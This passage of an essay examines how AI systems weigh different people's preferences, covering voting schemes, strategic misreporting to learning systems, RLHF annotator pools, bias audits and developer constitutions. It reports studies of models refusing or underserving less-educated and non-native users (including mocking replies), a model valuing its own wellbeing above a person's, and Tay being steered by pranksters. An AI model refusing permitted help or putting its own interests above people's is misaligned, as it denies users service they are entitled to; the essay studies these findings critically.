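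Posner and Weyl concede that the rich would have more influence than under majority rule, but argue that the rich couldn't use it to take money from the poor. Suppose a proposal takes $1 from everyone in the poorer half and gives $50 to everyone in the richest hundredth. Each rich person would spend at most $49, which buys seven votes. For every rich person there are fifty poor ones, who can stop the proposal by buying half a vote each for 25 cents. This is a good answer about transfers of money, but it doesn't cover the gardens and the pool. The refund doesn't help the losers much either. In one of Posner and Weyl's examples, a man who loses $800 from a project gets back only $12 more than he spent on votes.

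*Fixed-budget* schemes replace the dollars with credits. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) analyses a version in which everyone gets the same number of credits to spread over several referendums, so wealth no longer buys votes. If a vote is equally likely to change the outcome on every issue, people do best to buy votes on each issue in proportion to how much they care about it. Each person's votes are then their utilities, rescaled so that the squares add up to the same total for everyone, as in the method for allocating donor hearts.

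It therefore has the same weakness. If Ben cares only about the pool, he can buy 10 votes for it with his 100 credits. Ada cares just as much about the gardens, but also about the bus, the clinic and the school. If she spends 25 credits on each, she has only 5 votes for the gardens, and Ben can outvote her because he has fewer problems.

### Who can afford to be honest?

When people choose between two options by majority rule, nobody gains by voting against their own preference. Dasgupta and Maskin prove more generally that if any voting rule is immune to strategic voting over a given range of preferences, and also meets several other standard conditions there, including anonymity, then majority rule is the only rule that does so over that range.

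This immunity disappears when there are more options and no limit on what people might prefer. According to the philosopher Allan Gibbard's theorem, any rule that can produce more than two outcomes and isn't a dictatorship will sometimes give someone a reason to misrepresent what they want. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) applies the theorem to an AI that serves several people and learns their preferences by watching them. It shows that a common form of inverse reinforcement learning matches the average of what people do, and that an algorithm can quickly find a way to exploit this.

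Suppose the AI decides how long to run the garden sprinklers by averaging how long Ada and Ben run their own. Ada chooses 6 hours and Ben chooses 2, so the AI chooses 4. If Ben exaggerates by leaving his sprinkler off, the average falls to 3. Ada could bring it back to 4 by running hers for 8 hours, if she can pay for the extra water. Exaggerating is easier for people with spare time and money, though a large, determined group can manage without them. Fickinger and colleagues give the example of Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Within 24 hours, pranksters had trained it to make racist comments.

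But Ben's lie leaves him with a brown lawn. Fickinger and colleagues use this kind of loss to get around Gibbard's theorem. People first do something for themselves, and the AI learns from what they do. If they care enough about the direct results, misleading the AI isn't worth it.

For example, suppose the water could also go to a duck pond. Ada values the gardens at 0.5, the pond at 0.4 and the pool at 0.1. Ben has voted for the pool and a neighbour, Cleo, for the pond, and the AI breaks ties at random. If Ada votes for the gardens, each option has a one-third chance and her expected value is 0.33. If she votes for the pond, it wins and she gets 0.4, so she does better by lying. But suppose she also has to use a water ration of her own on whatever she votes for, and this matters to her as much as the AI's decision. Then honesty gives her 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83, while lying gives her 0.4 + 0.4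 = 0.8. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that in votes like this one, a voter could gain by lying under a third of her possible preferences if only the AI's decision matters, and under a ninth if her own action matters as much.

What does this mean for people who can do little for themselves? Let k be the importance of a person's own action relative to the AI's. The same geometry gives the share of preferences for which lying could pay as

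1 / (3(1 + 2k))

If Ben has a large garden and a private well, k might be 4, which makes his share about 4 percent. If Ada rents a room and depends on the village for all her water, k might be 0.1, which makes her share 28 percent. She is as honest as Ben, but she loses more by being honest. An AI that trusted people according to how much they would lose by lying would trust her less because she lacks opportunity. And this kind of AI can learn nothing from a person who can't act at all, perhaps because of illness.

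One remedy is to give Ada a bigger ration of her own before the AI starts watching, so that her choices have real consequences for her. As AI systems do more, though, people's own choices will probably have smaller consequences for them. In an earlier paper with the same title, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) point out that the more often the robot acts after a demonstration, the less weight people put on the demonstration itself. Everyone who relies on the AI would then have less reason to be honest.

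Annotators who compare chatbot responses usually aren't affected by their choice, so for them k is close to 0. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies annotators who misreport their preferences to steer a model, and finds a tension between rewarding honesty and maximising welfare. It proposes estimating each annotator's preferences separately and taking the median instead of the average. If Cleo runs her sprinkler for 5 hours, the median of 2, 5 and 6 is 5, and Ben can't lower it by cutting his 2 hours to 0. But the median ignores how strongly each person cares, so it may neglect someone with an urgent need.

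### Random dictators and limits on harm

Wojtowicz and colleagues make these trade-offs easier to compare by describing an AI by its impact, which is a list of how much its choices, on average, increase or decrease each feature of the outcomes that people care about. Each person's welfare is the sum of those numbers, weighted by that person's preferences.

Random dictatorship is one rule that makes honesty safe. For each question, the AI picks a person at random and does what that person would want. Ada's answer matters only when the AI picks her, and then she does best by telling the truth. Designers have to fix everyone's chances in advance, but they don't have to hold a lottery each time. They can instead train a single model that has the same average impact, or comes as close to it as they like. If all the chances are equal, the rule treats everyone alike and protects groups that are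 always in the minority. The four gardeners who always lose to six swimmers under majority rule would get their way 40 percent of the time.

Pooled RLHF already acts much like a random draw among annotators, in which each annotator's chance of being picked equals their share of the labels. So whoever recruits the annotators in effect decides how much each one counts.

Random dictatorship's main weakness is that it ignores how much people care. Suppose 99 villagers would each gain 1 unit of welfare from filling the pool, and one, who needs the water for dialysis at home, would lose 1,000. The AI would fill the pool 99 times out of 100. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how much welfare such a rule can lose in the worst case. In their four sets of real choices, they found no cases this extreme, and the losses were limited. When they modelled people as choosing almost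 perfectly, welfare also varied less between people under random dictatorship than under the other rules they compared.

An AI can also protect people directly, by maximising total welfare on the condition that nobody falls below some minimum. Suppose Ben and two others would each gain 2 units if the water went to the pool instead of the gardens, and Ada would lose 4. With equal weights, the pool wins by 6 to 4. If the AI must leave nobody worse off than a coin toss between the two options would, it has to toss the coin. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a minimum of this kind always works like extra weight for the people who would otherwise fall below it. Here Ada's weight rises from 1 to 1.5, which makes the two options tie.

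With the coin toss, the other three lose everything they would have gained. Over many decisions, an AI could do better by letting them have the pool and making it up to Ada in other decisions. In data from 2,387 people who compared chatbot responses, RLHF, random dictatorship and maximising total welfare all left some people worse off than they would have been with a model that answered at random. Setting a minimum level of welfare for each person prevented this but lowered the average, mostly because it protected a small number of people whose preferences conflicted with everyone else's.

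Ada gets extra weight because of what the decision would do to her, not because she is weak. With the minimum set at the coin toss, she gets the same protection even if the AI underestimates how strongly she feels, because shrinking all her utilities to a sixth of their true size would not turn a loss into a gain. But the rule no longer guarantees honesty, since someone who falsely claims that a decision would hurt them may also get extra weight. Somebody also has to choose the minimum, just as somebody has to choose the chances in a random dictatorship. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that this concentrates power in whoever chooses, and they leave open who that should be.

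## Whose values present AI systems reflect

Companies that build language models have already had to decide whose preferences count, usually without saying how much weight each person's preferences get. Power can affect whose preferences count through the text and feedback that shape a model, the answers it gives each person, the choices it makes between people, and how it settles disagreements among its users. Researchers have tested all four and found that they don't always favour the powerful.

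### Who supplies the text and the feedback

A language model first learns to predict text, much of it from the internet, so people who write a lot online influence it more than people who don't. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then gives influence to the people who compare its answers. For InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI relied on about 40 contractors. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) says that developers have often collected feedback from unrepresentative groups such as crowdworkers, technology workers and university students.

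They also analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 percent, and fewer than a quarter of people asked for any other value. Even those who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it, with some wanting sources, some expert opinion and some unpopular views. A wider pool of annotators would bring in more of these wishes, but a single reward model would still merge them. These respondents were also English-speaking crowdworkers, so people like Ada, with little free time, were probably still underrepresented.

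In 2023, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues tested whose views language models had absorbed by comparing nine models' answers to about 1,500 opinion survey questions with Americans' answers. Models trained only on text tended to answer like people with lower incomes. Models also trained on human feedback gave answers closer to those of people who were liberal, well educated and well off. Those models are now obsolete, but newer ones show a similar pattern.

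Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared the survey answers of ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. They asked each model every question 20 times and used its most common answer. To score how closely a model agreed with a person on a question, they divided the distance between the two answers by the number of possible answers and subtracted the result from 1. Averaged over all questions and people, the models scored between 0.58 and 0.75.

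People with higher incomes, more education and white-collar jobs got higher scores. The gap between those who felt most and least comfortable on their household income was 0.0385, or about a fifth of a step per question on questions with five possible answers, where one step is worth 0.2. The gap between Sweden and Bulgaria was larger, at 0.09, and remained after the researchers adjusted for differences in the countries' populations. Muslims had the lowest score of any social group, 0.035 below the average.

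Differences in power don't easily explain some of the results. People on farms or in the countryside matched the models better than people in big cities did, and people who spent the least time online also matched them well. On several questions about gender equality and gay rights, most of the models either supported equal rights or declined to answer, so some of the gap between social groups may come from these few topics.

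*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that reversing the order of a survey's possible answers, or asking for an answer in words instead of a number, often changed models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries that the survey was meant to measure. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 matched opinion in Slovakia and Mongolia surprisingly well, which the amount of text from those countries probably can't explain.

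Even a reliable survey of a model's opinions wouldn't show how much weight the model gives anyone. A doctor can share one patient's politics and still treat another just as well. A model that counted everyone equally could still resemble some people more than others. If 60 percent of people want one answer and 40 percent want another, a model that follows the majority will match the 60 percent perfectly and the rest not at all.

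A model can also match the public as a whole while getting every group wrong. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* gives an example with two groups of equal size, where 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other prefer an option. A model that swaps the two percentages still correctly predicts that half of all people prefer the option.

### Answers that depend on who is asking

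Better evidence about whether inference depends on power comes from experiments that keep the request the same and change who is asking. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put short biographies in front of multiple-choice questions. On a test of common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B all answered less accurately when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. Claude refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11 percent of the time, compared with 3.6 percent when there was no biography. Some of its refusals mocked the user's way of speaking. But language models wrote most of the biographies, which were close to caricatures, and the three models tested are now out of date.

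Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, used more realistic requests. They took real writing requests that Chinese speakers had made to chatbots and had a model translate each into several English versions, from very poor to excellent. They gave 5,000 of these versions to 34 open-weight models. The models mostly didn't copy spelling and grammar mistakes, but badly organised requests with a limited vocabulary got worse answers. For each aspect of fluency that mattered, a one-point improvement on a four-point scale raised the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five.

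This study comes close to directly testing whether people who want the same thing get the same help, and on average they didn't. The effect is modest, and some of it may be unavoidable. People who checked 100 of the translations rated them 4.13 out of 5 for keeping the original meaning, so some of the poorer versions may have left out information the models needed. The study also looked only at first answers. Ada could ask again, but she has less time to do so than Ben.

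What people think to ask also matters. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) took questions written by survey respondents, collected a model's advice, and simulated what would happen to someone who followed it. In the simulation, the advice given to people with less financial knowledge led to less wealth at 60, even though everyone had the same luck with jobs and investments. If Ada asks a vague question, an AI could ask what she is trying to achieve, as a financial adviser would, instead of treating the question as a complete statement of what she wants.

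Models also react to signs of who a person is. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) tested this by placing real conversations from 1,396 people before questions about medicine, law, benefits, politics and salaries. The right answer never depended on the person's identity. In some of these areas, Llama 3 and Qwen3 answered more than half the questions differently for Black and white users, or for women and men. The study counted any statistically detectable difference, however small, and its main results concern ethnicity, gender and age, not wealth.

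Other studies tell the model the person's social position directly. *Where Should I Study?* (2025) asked models to recommend universities. The universities that a Mistral model recommended to applicants described as low-class had a reputation score 41 percent lower than those it recommended to high-class applicants. A good adviser should consider whether Ada can afford the fees, but should also tell her about scholarships. If a model stops mentioning the best universities, it has assumed that she is less ambitious because she has fewer opportunities.

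In medicine, the direction of the bias varies. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's social background. The models recommended advanced scans significantly more often for high-income patients. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models. In 58 percent of cases, changing the patient's background significantly changed where two of them ranked the diagnosis that experts preferred. In one case of panic attacks, less educated patients got the better answer, because Qwen listed that diagnosis among its top three 98 percent of the time for them and 31 percent of the time for highly educated patients.

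He, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, asked five models to act as someone's assistant and decide whether to accept money for a one-hour delay to an appointment. They varied only the user's country and the offer, from $1 to $25. On average, the models accepted about $12 for users in Europe and $7.50 for users in Africa. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, accepted $6.30 for users in Europe and $1.10 for users in Africa. Average income explained 84 percent of the variation between countries in that model's answers, but much less in some other models' answers. Mistral Large 3 asked for $25 everywhere when the researchers reworded the question.

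The lower figures could be accurate, because a dollar usually matters more to someone with a lower income. An assistant that knew this might be right to accept $1.10. But suppose a clinic's AI has to delay either Ada or Ben and picks whoever will accept less money. Ada will always wait, although her hour matters as much to her as Ben's does to him. This method has the same bias as unweighted cost-benefit analysis.

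AI can also give the most help to people with the least education or interest in politics. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) compared how well voters' views matched the party they had voted for and the party a language model recommended. The predicted improvement from following the recommendation was 43 percent greater for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most, and 32 percent greater for the least educated than for the most educated. Social class made no significant difference. An AI can therefore reduce differences in competence, at least when it gets everyone's views in the same form and doesn't depend on how well they write.

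### How models choose between people

Researchers have also asked models to choose between outcomes for different people. Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), repeatedly offered models two outcomes, such as saving some number of people in one country or another, and made them pick one. For each group X, they fitted the curve

U(N) = a·ln(N) + b

where N is the number of people, and a and b are numbers estimated from the model's choices. The exchange rate between two groups is the number of people in one whose rescue has the same utility as rescuing one person in the other. If two groups have the same a, equal to 1, and b is 0.7 higher for the first, then one person in the first group counts as much as about two in the second.

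By this measure, GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan, so it didn't simply favour people in rich countries. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, the model may deny preferring one country's people to another's.

The result depends heavily on how the question is asked. *Randomness, Not Representation* compared the same countries using a scale with a neutral midpoint, and GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pair. When the midpoint was removed, it again favoured some countries. This suggests that the original exchange rates exaggerate a slight leaning, which the model follows only when it has to choose. The leaning could still matter, because an AI allocating a single donor heart would have to choose a recipient.

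Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether a model's exchange rates stay the same across tasks. They tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4, while the models wrote a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or just answered the question. The broad ranking of outcomes hardly changed, but for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across tasks was 2.47 times the lowest. The amount of money a model treated as equal to a human life also varied by a factor of almost two.

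The researchers also asked less serious questions, such as which of two countries has cooler people. An earlier study found that ChatGPT favoured richer countries, but on these subjective questions the Mistral, Qwen and Claude models leaned towards poorer ones, and every model moved further in that direction when writing a video script. So it makes little sense to say that a model gives each group of people one fixed weight. A developer who found a model fair on questions asked on their own would learn little about how it treats people when writing a news article.

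In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), 11 models faced conflicts between principles of medical ethics, and all of them chose justice most often. Justice usually meant sharing resources equally, and less often giving more to people with greater needs. If models do the same in practice, they will probably avoid favouring Ben for his money, but they may also fail to give Ada extra help when she is sicker.

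### When users disagree and nobody has chosen a rule

Suppose Ada and Ben share an assistant and ask it to choose a restaurant. Ada rates one option 1 and Ben rates it 9, while both rate another option 4. Adding their ratings favours the first, by 10 to 8. Counting only the less satisfied person's rating favours the second, by 4 to 1. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gave 1,200 conflicts like this to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Half used random ratings and half used real people's ratings of films.

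When nobody specified a rule, the models still recommended one of the options in 93 to 98 percent of cases. The table shows how often they recommended the option with the highest total. In nearly all the other cases where they made a recommendation, they chose the option that was best for the less satisfied person.

| Model | Random ratings, no instruction | Random ratings, model told to choose the rule | Film ratings, no instruction | Film ratings, model told to choose the rule |
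|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 52.8% | 26.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 81.0% | 60.9% | 86.0% |

The models made no mistakes in applying either rule when told which to use, but without that instruction none of them followed a settled rule. Asking exactly the same question again changed the recommendation in 8 percent of cases for GPT, 10 percent for Qwen and 20 percent for Claude. So whether Ada gets a dinner she can tolerate may depend partly on chance and on which assistant she and Ben use.

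The problem is easy to remedy. When the user told the models not to decide how to trade off the two people's wishes, they almost always explained what each rule would lead to and asked which to use. The models remained helpful in general after this instruction. When both people had the same favourite, GPT still recommended it every time, Claude 98.5 percent of the time and Qwen 83 percent.

Du didn't say whether either person was richer or better informed than the other, so the audit doesn't show whether models favour the powerful. It also assumes that the two people's ratings are on the same scale. The prompts labelled the two people "You" and "Other". If Ben is the one typing, an assistant that asks the user to pick a rule lets Ben choose it.

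### Whom developers tell their models to obey

Developers publish rules about whose instructions their models should follow. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should act on instructions from three kinds of principal: Anthropic, operators (businesses and individuals who build products with Claude) and users. Claude generally trusts them in that order, though not strictly. OpenAI's Model Spec, as of the end of 2025, has a similar chain of command, with OpenAI's rules first, then developers' instructions, then users'.

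Anthropic's constitution for Claude assigns authority based on responsibility rather than personal worth. Operators rank above users because they accept Anthropic's usage policies and take responsibility for how people use their products. Under the constitution, Anthropic has the final say on safety because current laws and norms make it responsible for Claude, not because it has any special wisdom. OpenAI says it aims to give developers and users as much control as possible within clear limits.

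So the authority to instruct an AI doesn't make someone's interests count for more. If the clinic tells its assistant to discuss only appointments, the assistant should obey even if Ada wants help with her taxes, but her health is still no less important than the clinic's profits. Under the constitution, operators can restrict what Claude does for users but can't turn it against those users. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and should give basic safety information when a life is at risk.

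The constitution applies the same distinction to third parties, who have no authority over Claude but whose wellbeing it should still care about. If Claude negotiates for Ben, it should be honest and considerate towards Ada but shouldn't represent her interests, just as people expect of a human agent. But if Ben can afford a negotiating agent and Ada can't, he gains an advantage even though the AI treats her decently. More generally, authority can give a person's interests more weight, because whoever writes the instructions decides what the AI tries to achieve. People like Ada usually use AI systems that somebody else has set up.

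Both companies address extreme concentrations of power. Anthropic points out that people who seized power illegitimately in the past needed soldiers, officials and others to cooperate. It wants Claude to refuse, as those soldiers and officials could have, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether the power is subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether the action is open or secret. OpenAI rules out using its models to undermine people's autonomy or their participation in civic life. These rules mainly address coups and mass manipulation, and give much less guidance on the ordinary advantages that Ben has over Ada. They are also only evidence of what each company intends its model to do.

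### Asking the public

Companies have tried a few times to let the public influence these rules. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose principles for an AI and vote on one another's proposals. The two organisations turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public version put more emphasis on impartiality and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities.

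The researchers then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on the company's. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. On a test covering nine kinds of social difference, the public's model showed less bias, especially about disability and physical appearance. The two models reflected similar political views. Anthropic later added a principle about disability rights to the constitution it used for Claude 3. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that the public input came only from people in the United States.

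OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world in 2025 and compared their views with its Model Spec. The participants mostly agreed with it, and OpenAI changed some of the rules where they didn't. OpenAI chose the participants, the questions and which results to adopt. The public therefore had influence only as long as the company wanted to listen, which is much weaker than a vote.

A cheaper approach is to simulate the public. *Utility Engineering* used American census data to create profiles of imaginary citizens, had language models express those citizens' preferences, and trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the results. The model's agreement with the majority of the simulated citizens rose from 73 to 91 percent. This shows that developers can change the preferences a model expresses once they have a target, but not that real citizens would choose that target.

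There is good reason to doubt that simulated people would answer as real people do. *Randomness, Not Representation* found that when models were prompted to answer as people from particular countries, their answers differed more from real people's than the answers of people from different countries differed from one another. A simulated Ada may therefore give answers based on a language model's stereotype of poor people. A developer who gave her an equal vote would be giving it to that stereotype, so it would be better to pay the real Ada for an evening of her time.
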